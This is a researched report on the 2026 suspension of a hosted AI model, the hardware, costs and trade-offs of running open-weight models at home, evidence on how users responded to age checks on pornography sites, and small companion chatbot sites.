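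Rozenshtein thinks export law applies most clearly to model weights, because the weights are the technology itself. Sending them abroad is therefore easier to classify as an export than answering a foreigner's question.

### One switch for every user

Fable ran on several clouds and in many companies' products, in most of the world's countries, yet users lost access less than five hours after the government's letter. The government wrote to one company, which could disable the model and ask its cloud partners to do the same, so it did not have to find individual users.

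A similar order could not have removed a model from people's own disks. *The Wrong Lever*, by adakonig, argues that the order will push AI towards open weights because governments cannot switch them off. That may happen, though nineteen days without one model is a small loss compared with the expense and lower quality of the alternatives.

European politicians worried about countries, rather than individuals, losing access to AI. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. Running an open-weight model on European computers would address that worry. Buying from a second American company would do less to address it. On the day Mythos partly returned, OpenAI announced that it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request.

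### The case for being able to withdraw a model

On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in law, but that this order had not followed one. A bipartisan bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would force technology companies to build a kill switch into their AI systems, according to the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), which opposes the bill.

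If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June, everyone who downloaded them would have had the hacking abilities that Anthropic reserved for Glasswing members, because Fable and Mythos are the same model underneath. Only the refusals trained into the model would have restricted their use. When Amazon's researchers reported a problem two days later, Anthropic could have published a corrected version, but the people most interested in carrying out attacks would have had no reason to install it.

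Because Anthropic hosts Fable, it could withdraw the model, train a better filter and apply it to every user on the day the model returned. It could also monitor for attacks, and for this it requires customers' Fable data to be kept for 30 days. GitHub notes that this condition did not apply to the other Claude models in Copilot. The data kept to catch misusers also includes everyone else's conversations, and such logging is one of the things self-hosters want to avoid.

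The June suspension showed that withdrawing a model takes effect quickly, which would matter a great deal with a worse fault. But it is not a clear example of prevented harm. If weaker models could find the same flaws, withdrawing Fable contained very little.

### What self-hosting would have saved

Users could not have prepared for the suspension by downloading Fable, because Anthropic never published its weights. A self-hoster could have kept a different model running, but the open-weight models that fit on a home computer are much weaker. Most customers had a better fallback, since Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed online throughout.

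Self-hosting would have helped someone whose work an open-weight model could already do. Their model would have kept working on 12 June and would not have been more restricted on 1 July. Legion, however, said it needed Fable in particular. A less capable model on its own machines would have kept its software running but would not have replaced Fable.

Even a self-hoster whose model is good enough today still depends on some company to publish the weights of a better one.

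## Running an open-weight model on a home computer

Running a model at home takes a file of weights, a runtime to do the arithmetic, a chat program, and a computer with enough memory. The software is free, and a beginner can install it in minutes. Memory is the hard part. How much a computer has determines which models it can run, and the memory's speed largely determines how fast they answer. Memory also became much more expensive during 2026.

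### The file, the runtime and the chat program

The weights usually come as one or more very large files. Many home users download them in a format called GGUF, which stores the weights together with the settings a runtime needs. The same model often comes in several GGUF sizes, from nearly full quality to heavily compressed.

AMD's *What is llama.cpp?* describes llama.cpp as an open-source library that runs language models on a computer's main processor as well as on a graphics card, so it works even without a powerful card. Its core developers work for the model hub Hugging Face. The llama.cpp documentation gives one command that downloads a model from Hugging Face and runs it, and another that starts a server with a chat page for the browser. The library can therefore handle everything from downloading a model to chatting with it, but only for someone comfortable typing commands.

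The other popular programs make this easier. Ollama is a command-line tool and runtime for managing local models, according to *Switch to offline mode*, a JetBrains help page for programmers, and it has its own model library. LM Studio is a desktop application that AMD's *Running and Serving LLMs with LM Studio* calls a graphical wrapper for llama.cpp. Jan, the open-source application that Privacy International recommends, is a chat program for people who don't want to use a command line. All three let people download a model and start chatting in minutes, without a subscription or an API key, according to *Why Running AI Locally Has Gone Mainstream in 2026*, an article by the computer retailer Newegg.

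Several of these programs can also act as a server. LM Studio, for example, accepts requests from other devices on the home network in the same format that OpenAI's servers use, so software written for OpenAI's API can often use the local model instead. This lets one computer run the model for a whole household. The person who sets it up decides who may use the model and with what instructions, much as a provider does for its customers.

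### What works without the internet

Once the model is on the disk, almost everything works offline. LM Studio's *Offline Operation* says that chatting, asking questions about documents and running the local server need no connection, and that nothing a user types into a chat leaves the device. A connection is needed to search for models, download models or new runtimes, and check for updates, and for any web search by the model.

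Most self-hosters deal with an outside company at least once. LM Studio contacts Hugging Face when a user searches for a model, and any site that supplies a file can record the IP address that requested it. The site can learn which model someone downloaded, but not what they later typed into it. LM Studio also accepts files from elsewhere, such as a friend's disk, so a user can set up a computer that never contacts a model hub.

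### How much memory a model needs

The weights have to be in memory while the model runs, because the runtime reads them again for every token, the word or piece of a word that a model writes at each step. Specifications usually give the number of weights as "parameters", and the memory they need is:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits each, so a model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 GB. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, which reduces the same model to 30 GB at 8 bits or 15 GB at 4 bits.

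The conversation needs memory too. Language models contain attention layers, which relate each token to the earlier ones. For every token so far, each of these layers stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, so that the runtime doesn't have to calculate them again. The size of this store is:

memory in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × bytes per number

The 2 is for the key and the value. Heads are parallel parts of one attention layer, and the head size is how many numbers are in each key or value. For a model with 48 layers, 8 key-value heads of size 128 and 2 bytes per number, a conversation of 32,768 tokens, or very roughly 25,000 English words, needs about 6.4 GB. A conversation twice as long needs twice as much, so a model that fits in memory at the start of a chat can run out later.

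Both results are minimums, because a "4-bit" file usually averages more than 4 bits per weight and the runtime needs some working space. The file keeps some sensitive weights at higher precision and adds scaling factors. For example, the 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 would need 15.5 GB at exactly 4 bits per weight, but Intelligibberish (2026), a technical blog, puts the real figure at about 20 GB.

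On most PCs with a separate graphics card, a model needs to fit in the card's own memory, known as VRAM, to run at full speed. A model that outgrows it may still run, but slowly. Vulkan's *Hardware & VRAM Budgeting* explains that the operating system starts moving data into the computer's main memory, which is much slower. Windows Central's *Just what sort of GPU do you need to run local AI* describes one model that outgrew VRAM when the conversation length reached about 16,000 tokens. The main processor had to help, and performance fell sharply.

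### What quantisation costs in quality

Quantisation rounds each weight to one of 256 values at 8 bits, 16 at 4 bits or 4 at 2 bits. *A beginner's guide to Local AI with Inkling, Qwen, and Unsloth*, from the AI hardware seller GPU Partner, compares this to saving a photograph with fewer shades of grey, which produces faint bands at 4 bits and a blotchy picture at 2 bits. Runtimes reduce the rounding error by scaling each small group of weights separately, so the 16 values available at 4 bits can differ from group to group.

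At 8 bits the loss seems negligible. Qwen, the AI team of the Chinese company Alibaba, publishes an 8-bit version of its model Qwen3.8-27B and says it scores nearly the same as the original.

Most home users go down to 4 bits, where the evidence is less clear. NVIDIA's *Develop Local AI Apps* recommends Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format, to llama.cpp users as the best for performance "while retaining quality". GPU Partner finds that some kinds of work come out much the same after quantisation, but others may be nearly unusable. Both companies sell hardware for local AI, so GPU Partner's warning is a little more credible than NVIDIA's reassurance.

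Developers usually publish scores for the full-precision model, which a 4-bit copy may not match. NVIDIA advises developers to test a model on examples of their own work, which is good advice for home users too. llama.cpp supports versions as small as 1.5 bits, which save more memory but use much coarser rounding.

### Why memory limits speed

To write one token, the computer has to read from memory every weight that the model uses for that token. This sets an upper limit on speed:

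tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Micro Center's *Why VRAM and Memory Bandwidth are Key for Powering Local AI* names memory and its bandwidth (the amount of data it can deliver each second) as the biggest limits on local AI. A capable processor still matters, particularly when the model has to process a long document before it starts to answer.

Measurements fit the formula well. *The LLM Time Machine* timed models on a MacBook Pro with Apple's M5 Max chip and 128 GB of memory. At 4 bits, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 generated 8 tokens a second and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 generated 22. For each token, the computer must read at least 36 GB of weights for the larger model and 13.5 GB for the smaller. Multiplying size by speed gives almost the same rate for both, 288 GB a second for the larger model and 297 GB a second for the smaller.

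A mixture-of-experts model runs faster than a dense model of the same size because the computer reads only some of its weights for each token, whereas a dense model uses all of them. Much of the network consists of blocks called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. But the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay in memory, and a mixture-of-experts model needs as much memory as a dense one.

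Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. At 4 bits per parameter, the whole model takes up 17.5 GB, but the computer reads only about 1.5 GB per token. A dense model of the same size, which uses every parameter for each token, would be much slower on the same computer. *Mac Studio 2026* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the technology writer Federico Viticci, who reports a speed of about 17 tokens a second on a basic M4 Mac mini with 16 GB of memory. The 4-bit weights don't fit in that much memory, so the computer must either leave part of the file on its storage drive or use a smaller version.

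### Three current models, from a laptop to a rack of servers

For an ordinary laptop with 16 GB of memory, Qwen3.5-9B is a realistic choice. GPU Partner suggests it for graphics cards with 8 to 12 GB. At 4 bits, its 9 billion parameters need 4.5 GB, which leaves room for the operating system, a browser and a conversation of moderate length. If the laptop's memory delivers 100 GB a second, the model can generate at most 22 tokens a second. According to Intelligibberish, Google's smaller Gemma 4 E2B is about 1.5 GB, small enough for a phone, and generates more than 60 tokens a second on small devices.

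Qwen3.8-27B suits a high-end graphics card or a desktop with a lot of memory. According to Qwen's 2026 specifications, it is a dense model with 27 billion parameters that handles text, images and video. Its weights need 13.5 GB at 4 bits. Only 16 of its 64 layers use full attention, each with 4 key-value heads of size 256. The other 48 use a method whose memory use doesn't grow with the conversation. The formula should therefore count only the 16 full-attention layers, which gives about 2.1 GB for 32,768 tokens. If all 64 layers used full attention, the figure would be 8.6 GB.

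The longest conversation the model supports without special settings, 262,144 tokens, would need about 17 GB, more than the weights. At half that length, GPU Partner calculates a total of 24.9 GB for the 4-bit version, which fits in the 32 GB of Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card. The 8-bit version would need 36.7 GB and wouldn't fit.

Nvidia gives the card's bandwidth as 1,792 GB a second, so the formula gives a maximum of about 130 tokens a second. Real speeds will be lower. On the MacBook Pro, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model generated 22 tokens a second. That is faster than most people read, but Qwen3.8 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. If it reasons for 10,000 tokens at that speed, the answer takes more than seven minutes to begin. Qwen recommends allowing up to 262,144 tokens of reasoning for the hardest tasks, which could take over three hours on the same laptop.

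Few home computers could run Mistral Large 4, a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model whose weights the Paris company Mistral published in October 2026. The weights alone take up about 500 GB of memory at 4 bits each. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that Mistral also released a quantised version that runs on four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 data-centre chips.

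Stanciuc puts Mistral Large 4's active parameters at 52 billion. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, gave 49 billion for the preview three weeks earlier. With either figure, a computer would read about 25 GB per token instead of 500 GB, so a machine with enough memory could run the model at a usable speed. Franzen also reported that Mistral planned to use its own licence. If that licence restricts use, the model would be "weights available" rather than "open weights" in the G7's vocabulary.

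| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Read per token at 4 bits | Speed limit at 300 GB a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 4.5 GB | 4.5 GB | 67 tokens a second |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 13.5 GB | 22 tokens a second |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion, about 50 billion active | 500 GB | about 25 GB | 12 tokens a second, on a machine that could hold it |

Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, is larger than Mistral Large 4. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need about 1,400 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter.

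### What the hardware costs in late 2026

Graphics card prices rose 35 per cent in the three months to the end of October, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which tracks the cheapest card in stock in each of ten countries. Even the entry-level RTX 5050, which has 8 GB of memory, rose from $310 to $420 in the United States within a month. *GPU prices keep surging in 2026* (Bendle, 2026) attributes the high prices partly to the rising cost of video memory.

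The RTX 5090 has had the most visible price increase. Its list price was $1,999, or €2,099 in Germany. By September the cheapest one in Germany cost more than €5,200, according to TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026). In the United States it costs at least $5,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*, and TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 6000 rumor points to a 2027 launch* mentions prices of $9,000.

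The main alternative is a computer with a large pool of shared memory, most of which a model can use. Apple's Mac Studio starts at $2,499 with the M5 Max chip, which supports up to 128 GB, and at $5,499 with the M5 Ultra and 96 GB. Upgrading the Ultra to 256 GB costs another $4,000. The 512 GB version went on sale in late October from $22,299. TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* calculates that this memory upgrade costs about 3.9 times as much per gigabyte as it did in 2025.

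The table below estimates the largest model each machine could hold at 4 bits if the owner left a fifth of the memory free for the conversation and other programs.

| Hardware | Memory | Lowest price, autumn 2026 | Largest model at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5050 card | 8 GB | $420 | 13 billion parameters |
| RTX 5090 card | 32 GB | $5,000 | 51 billion |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 96 GB | $5,499 | 154 billion |
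| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 256 GB | about $9,500 | 410 billion |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 512 GB | $22,299 | 819 billion |

The card prices don't include the rest of the computer. For about the price of an RTX 5090 alone, a buyer can get a complete Mac with three times as much memory. *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here* (Ackerman, 2026) describes new PC desktops and laptops also built for local AI, including Nvidia's DGX Spark and AMD's Ryzen AI Halo, whose best versions have 128 GB of memory. Tom's Hardware's *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review* found the Mac Studio faster than the DGX Spark.

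Even the largest Mac can't comfortably hold a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits, because the weights would leave only 12 GB for everything else. The owner would need a version with fewer bits or a second machine. Pandey (2026), in *512GB Mac Studio arrives with a jaw-dropping price*, points out that two 256 GB Macs cost less than one with 512 GB, and Apple lets people cable several together to share the work. Three 256 GB Macs would hold Mistral Large 4 with plenty of room, for roughly $28,500.

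Ackerman says a Claude or ChatGPT subscription usually costs $20 to $200 a month. An RTX 5090 at $5,000 costs as much as 25 months of the most expensive subscription or more than 20 years of the cheapest. Buying hardware to save money therefore makes sense only for heavy users, and the subscription comes with a stronger model. Someone who already owns a suitable laptop or gaming PC doesn't need to buy hardware, and the model itself is free.

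### How far home models trail hosted ones

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. On the index it used, which combines many benchmarks, the average difference was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 the group had put the average lag at around three months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

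But this estimate covers open-weight models of any size, and the best of them are far too large for a home computer. In an older estimate for home hardware, from August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a single RTX 5090 matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks. The card cost less than $2,500 at the time and now costs at least twice as much, so even if the lag hasn't changed, fewer people can afford to stay that close to the best models.

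Qwen's own figures suggest that the lag is still about that long. Qwen compared Qwen3.8-27B with Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model that Anthropic released in February 2026 and has since replaced with stronger ones. Qwen3.8-27B scored slightly lower on graduate-level science questions (89.2 per cent against 91.3) and clearly lower on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge (30.8 against 40.0). It scored higher on using a computer through its screen (84.3 against 72.7).

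Some of these comparisons favour the home model. On SWE-bench Pro, a coding test, Qwen reports 61.7 per cent for its model and 53.4 for Opus. But Qwen corrected faulty tasks before testing its own models, and used Anthropic's published score for Opus. On several coding benchmarks, Qwen also allowed conversations of up to 256,000 tokens, which many home computers couldn't hold. Its published scores are for the full-precision weights.

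Larger open-weight models don't completely close the gap with hosted models. Mistral published a blind test in which human graders compared answers to coding requests. The graders preferred Mistral Large 4 to the leading open-weight models in the comparison, but preferred Anthropic's hosted Claude Opus 5.5 to Mistral Large 4 on 78 per cent of prompts. Mistral had little reason to publish a result unfavourable to its own model unless it was roughly right.

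The models that people can run on hardware they already own are also improving. *The LLM Time Machine* compared the best models from September 2024 and April 2026 that could run on the same MacBook. The newer model scored 86 on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, up from 71 for the older one. It had 27 billion parameters instead of 72 billion and ran 2.7 times as fast. Better hosted models exist, and people will probably notice the difference on difficult programming or research tasks, but they may not when they want help with letters, summaries or simple code.

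### Setup, electricity and maintenance

Installing the software is relatively easy. Hunt (2026), in *As a relative AI novice, I set up free local AI*, had a model running on a laptop in about five minutes. Setup on a Windows PC takes 10 to 15 minutes, not counting the download, according to GPU Partner's guide. At 100 megabits a second, a 13.5 GB model takes about 18 minutes to download and a 500 GB model takes more than 11 hours.

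Choosing a suitable setup takes longer than installing it. The user has to pick a model, a level of quantisation and a conversation length that together fit in memory, and has to do without features that a hosted product may include. Qwen, for instance, planned official built-in tools and a default conversation length of one million tokens for its hosted version of Qwen3.8-27B. Local users may be able to set up some of these features themselves.

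Electricity costs little compared with the hardware. A gaming PC that draws 600 watts and works for two hours a day uses 36 kilowatt-hours a month, which costs about $6.50 at 18 cents per kilowatt-hour. Running AI agents all day would cost several times as much. Apple's machines are more energy-efficient. Apple representatives told the journalist Jason Snell, quoted in Tsai's roundup, that four linked Mac Studios can run from a single standard wall outlet.

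Worldline's developer guide *Offline with LM Studio* warns that models downloaded from the internet can contain malicious code. The risk depends partly on the file format. Some older formats can include instructions that run when a program opens the file, whereas GGUF is meant to hold only data. A flaw in the runtime could still let a specially made GGUF file do damage. Anyone can upload a modified copy of a well-known model to a model hub, so it is safer to download from the original developer or an established publisher than from an unknown account.

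Users also have to keep track of updates. LM Studio checks for new versions of itself when it's online, but updating the application doesn't improve the model's weights. Somebody who downloaded Qwen3.6-27B has to find out for themselves about its successor, which, according to Qwen, scored 73.0 per cent on a test of coding in a terminal, compared with 63.4 per cent for Qwen3.6-27B. A computer kept offline for privacy also misses security fixes for its runtime, though being offline removes many of the ways an attacker could reach it.

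### When the model is too large for the house

People who want to run a trillion-parameter model without spending more than $20,000 will probably have to rent hardware. A cloud company can supply four data-centre chips by the hour, but the renter again needs an account, has to pay a bill and must follow terms of use. The same was true for mySociety when it rented hardware for a far smaller model.

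Running a model without relying on any provider is therefore cheapest with the weakest models. A 9-billion-parameter model runs on laptops many people already own, but the open-weight models closest to the best hosted ones need either a rented server or hardware that costs as much as a car.

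## What users did when pornography sites began checking ages

Pornography sites began checking ages three years before ChatGPT started predicting its users' ages, so researchers have had time to measure how visitors responded. Louisiana's law requiring these checks took effect on 1 January 2023. By June 2026, 25 American states had passed such laws, and the Supreme Court had allowed Texas's to take effect. Since 25 July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required checks on sites where users upload pornography. In both countries, the sites that obeyed lost many of their visitors. Some people stopped visiting pornography sites, but others moved to sites without checks or hid their location.

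### Google searches in the American states

The two largest pornography sites in the United States responded differently to the state laws. Pornhub complied by checking visitors' ages in Louisiana and blocking everyone, including adults, in nearly every later state. XVideos, based in the Czech Republic, continued without checks. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) compared Google searches for the two sites, for "porn" and for virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a person's traffic through another place so that websites see the wrong location.

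To measure a law's effect, the researchers had to estimate how many searches there would have been without it. They used a method called synthetic control, which builds an imaginary twin of the state from states that had no such law:

synthetic Louisiana = (share 1 × state 1) + (share 2 × state 2) + …

No share can be negative, and the shares add up to 1. The method sets them so that the twin's searches before the law match Louisiana's as closely as possible. If the twin's searches and Louisiana's then diverge when the law takes effect, the difference is the estimated effect.

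To analyze the states together, the researchers used a more general version of the method. It identifies the ups and downs the states share, uses earlier data to estimate how strongly each state follows them, and projects that forward. The researchers registered their hypotheses and main method in advance. According to their preprint, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), they repeated the analysis with other reasonable choices, such as different start dates, and the 3,200 estimates agreed with the hypotheses.

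The table gives the average change over the three months after a law took effect. Google reports searches on a scale where 100 is the busiest week for that term.

| Search term | Change in points | Change compared with no law |
|---|---|---|
| Pornhub (obeyed the laws) | −33.8 | −51% |
| XVideos (did not) | +27.9 | +48.1% |
| VPN | +13.3 | +23.6% |
| Porn | +3.5 | +4.3% |

Each search term has its own scale, so a point for Pornhub may represent a different number of searches than a point for XVideos. Comparing the rows therefore can't show that nearly everyone who left Pornhub went to XVideos. Google also judges location by internet address, so a Texan using a VPN can show up as a searcher in another state, which makes the fall in Texas look larger than it was.

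Searches are also an imperfect proxy for visits, though a fairly good one. The preprint reports that their correlation with estimated traffic was 0.84 for Pornhub and 0.81 for XVideos. A more serious limit for anyone interested in chatbots is that Pornhub mostly blocked access instead of asking for ID, so the study is better evidence of how people react to losing a site than of how they react to an ID check.

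### Why searches cannot separate minors from adults

Google's public figures give the volume of searches by place and time but not the searchers' ages, so they can't show whether the laws kept minors out, as intended. Suppose, for illustration, that minors made 10 of every 100 searches for Pornhub before a law, and that searches then fell by 51. The total would be the same whether minors stopped searching and adults made 41 fewer searches, or minors carried on as before and adults made 51 fewer.

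### Where the hours went

*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) used better data on adults. The data were browsing records from about 550,000 American internet users who had agreed to let the measurement company Comscore track their devices. The records show minutes spent on each site and tie each device to a fixed home location, so a VPN doesn't hide the visit. The researchers compared devices in states where Pornhub had just closed with those in states where it was still open.

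Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 leading pornography sites before the restrictions:

- about 50 had been on sites that never restricted access, and could continue as before;
- 30 continued on the restricted sites, apparently through VPNs;
- 10 moved from restricted sites to unrestricted ones;
- 10 stopped.

Only a fifth of the time on restricted sites disappeared. The researchers inferred the VPN figure from the time that remained on blocked sites, because Comscore doesn't record whether a VPN is on. They give decent reasons for thinking that other explanations, such as people looking at the closure notice, account for little of that time. The records also exclude private browsing windows, and 87 per cent of the devices were desktop computers, whereas most people watch pornography on phones.

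Comscore has no data on minors' own devices, so Brown and colleagues looked for indirect evidence, which was mixed. Adults aged 18 to 24 cut back less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because they used VPNs more. If teenagers behave like these younger adults, the laws did little to reduce their pornography use. But pornography use fell more on desktop computers in homes with children than in homes without, which might mean that children had been viewing it on the family computer and stopped. The researchers call the evidence on minors inconclusive.

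So much activity survived partly because many sites ignored the laws. Georgia Tech researchers found age-verification companies' software on more than 1,500 websites in Georgia and Texas, but still judged compliance low among sites that describe themselves as mainly adult. Their automated search could have missed checks that appear only after a login.

### Britain after July 2025

Britain's pornography sites are a closer parallel to the chatbot companies, because the largest ones mostly stayed open and asked for proof of age. Ofcom, the communications regulator, counted over 69 million completed checks on 32 services of various kinds in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. According to Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), all ten of the most popular pornography sites and most of the top 100 now have checks.

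Estimated daily visitors to some 21,000 adult sites fell by about a third. Pornhub reported a drop of 77 per cent, according to the BBC's *Pornhub says UK visitors down 77% since age checks came in*. Both falls may be overstated, since traffic estimates miss people who were already connected to a VPN when they opened a site. But some of the decline is probably real, as 47 per cent of the adults in a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child-protection charity, said they had reduced the amount of pornography they watched.

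Ofcom also looked at 17 sites that had never added checks. Traffic grew at ten of them, by 8 to 365 per cent, with the biggest percentage gains at sites that had started very small. Average traffic across the 17 stayed roughly level, so this group did not absorb most of the visitors that the checked sites lost, but those visitors could have gone to thousands of other sites. Since January 2026 the number of top-100 sites with checks has steadily fallen, because sites without them have climbed into the list.

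Many adults who refused the checks were worried about their personal data, as were critics of age checks on Claude and ChatGPT. In an Ofcom survey of people who had given up online pornography because they were worried about proving their age, 76 per cent didn't want to share personal information with such sites and 71 per cent distrusted the outside companies that run the checks.

VPN use rose sharply and stayed high. Ofcom now estimates that VPN phone and tablet apps have 2.2 million daily users in Britain, up from 1.2 million before 25 July 2025. This estimate replaces an older series from a different data supplier, in which use peaked at about 1.5 million and fell to 900,000 by November. The older figures still circulate, including in BMG Research's *Children’s circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a survey for the British government published a day before Ofcom's report. Neither series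 shows how many of the users were children or why they wanted a VPN.

### What British children did

The best evidence on children comes from Ofcom's *Children's Passive Online Measurement* (2026), which used monitoring software instead of survey questions. The software ran on the devices of 701 children aged 8 to 14 for 28 days each, between October 2025 and March 2026. Eight per cent of the children opened at least one pornography site. Half of those, 4 per cent of the panel, opened at least one site without age checks, and the other half opened only sites with them. Sixty-five per cent of visits lasted less than ten seconds, which suggests that many children met an age check and left.

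Five children visited pornography sites in both this round and an earlier one, held before the main duties took effect. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to 8, but four of the five visited more sites than before. One 14-year-old boy used only Pornhub in the first round but opened 25 different sites in the second, spending twice as long on them in total.

Five children are far too few to generalise from, and Ofcom changed its methods between the rounds, so it can't compare the full panels. The study shows what children did once checks existed but not how many fewer saw pornography because of them. It also shows how much sites without age checks can matter, because one child, whom Ofcom left out of its averages, used only such sites and accounted for more than half of the time the panel spent on pornography sites.

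Ofcom concludes that checks work on individual sites that apply them properly, but not yet across the whole sector. Children's wider experience online has barely changed. In late 2025, 73 per cent of children aged 11 to 17 recalled seeing harmful content in the previous four weeks, compared with 70 per cent in the spring before the duties began.

A May 2026 BMG Research survey of 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 suggests that choosing another service is more common than getting round a check. Fifty-three per cent said they had deliberately picked a website, app or game because it had no age check or because the check looked easy. In answer to a separate question, 39 per cent said they had at some point got round a check, usually a simple one such as a date-of-birth box. Only 10 per cent had done so by changing their apparent location.

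Surveys are a weak guide to VPN use in particular. BMG Research found that 31 per cent of those aged 16 and 17 had ever used a VPN, while an Ofcom survey three months earlier put the figure at 77 per cent. Four years before the checks, City, University of London's *Four in five UK 16 and 17-year-olds have seen online pornography* (2021) reported that 46 per cent of this age group had already used a VPN or Tor, a browser that hides its user's location.

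### The argument that chatbot checks will do the same

*When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (Tech Policy Press, 2025) applies these findings to AI. It comes from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, where two of the search study's researchers work. The article points out that age-check laws are written for sites with a stock of material that somebody can classify. Many American laws, for example, apply once a third of a site's content is pornographic. A chatbot writes each answer on request and has no such stock, so a legislature that wants to cover chatbots has to write different rules.

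The article warns that badly designed rules could backfire. Just as people left pornography sites that checked ages for ones that didn't, children shut out of mainstream chatbots might turn to offshore companies that regulators can't reach, or to open models that they run themselves. Either could leave them with less protection than before. The article doesn't estimate the size of this risk. The risk matters more now than when the article appeared, since by August 2026 there were nearly 100 chatbot bills in American states, according to ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026).

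### How well the comparison holds

The comparison with pornography sites holds fairly well for offshore chatbot services, because in both cases users can open a different site in seconds. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported that some banned users looked for companion sites with fewer restrictions after Character.AI closed open-ended chat to under-18s.

Self-hosting is much harder, and a teenager may not own a suitable computer or be allowed to install software on it. The American browsing data suggest that most people don't go to that much trouble. Users kept three times as many hours on the familiar site through a VPN as they moved to other sites, and almost all the hours they moved went to the two biggest sites without checks. Brown and colleagues found no meaningful shift to obscure sites, which were far easier to reach than a local model is to set up.

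Phone apps that run small models weaken this objection, because installing one is much like installing any other app. A model small enough for a phone might satisfy someone who wants private answers to simple questions, but it is a poor replacement for a character that a teenager has talked to for months.

VPNs let many people keep using Pornhub because its blocks depended on location. OpenAI predicts users' ages in nearly every country and Character.AI's rule covers all its users under 18, so a VPN does little to get around their restrictions. Their users might therefore be more likely to give up or move to another service than pornography users were.

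Many teenagers also have less reason to leave ChatGPT than to leave a pornography site that shuts them out, because ChatGPT still helps them with homework. In Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), more than half of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they had used chatbots to find information or do schoolwork, but only 16 per cent had used them for casual conversation and 12 per cent for emotional support or advice. Character.AI's teenage users lost what they came for, so they are the most likely to have done what users of pornography sites did.

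### No measurement of minors who self-host

None of these studies, surveys or traffic counts measures minors moving to self-hosted models, and none shows how many adults have done so. In Pew's figures, as charted by Scientific American, the chatbots teenagers use most are all hosted: ChatGPT (59 per cent), Gemini (23 per cent) and Meta AI (20 per cent). Web traffic data doesn't show where Character.AI's teenagers went either, because the measurement company Similarweb doesn't separate out under-18s in its demographic data, as Sherwood News' *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* notes. A model running on a laptop produces no web visits, and download counts from a model hub don't include the downloader's age or show whether anyone used the file.

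The pornography evidence reasonably supports the warning about offshore chatbots, but the warning about local models is still a guess. Ofcom could test part of that second warning in the next round of its study, planned for later in 2026, by counting the apps that run models on the device. Its tracking software records which apps children open on their phones, tablets and computers.

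## Companion sites built on open-weight models, and the protections a downloaded model lacks

Some of the companion sites that attract people leaving Character.AI run on open-weight models, so they don't have to follow the rules of OpenAI or Anthropic. But using one isn't self-hosting, because the model runs on somebody else's computer, and that person can read the chats, change the characters or sell the site.

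### Sites run by one or two people

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) profiles four developers of small services on which people chat with invented friends and partners. One of them, Minh Luong, who is based in London, built OpenCharacter by himself. He says it has 100,000 users, and he has sold it to an undisclosed buyer. Users could connect models of their choice, including open-source models that had no safety guardrails and would "pretty much say anything".

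The Bureau describes the type of model used by only one of the four sites, OpenCharacter, so the other three provide little information about open weights in particular, but they do show who runs companion sites. Noé Campo built Seewa AI in Paris in three weeks and had nearly 400 users. Dennis Colley launched HereHaven from Canada in January, and Rudolf Fancsiki runs AICHIKI from Romania with his wife.

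The developers knew little about their users' ages. Luong collected no age data, but he thought his users were "on the younger side" and that most chats were romantic or sexual role play. Colley estimated that HereHaven's core users were "16 to 25, give or take". Fancsiki had raised AICHIKI's declared minimum age from 13 to 16, but said stronger checks would only drive users away.

Users also had less privacy than they may have thought. Seewa AI told them that their conversations were encrypted and stayed between them and their companion, but Campo could read every one. The site had also tagged about a third of the photographs users uploaded as intimate. Luong could also read chats and found some disturbing.

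An operator who reads chats can use them to protect people. Fancsiki and his wife review conversations that their system flags. But Campo also built a system that sends users who have been away for several days an email based on their last conversation, such as "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?"

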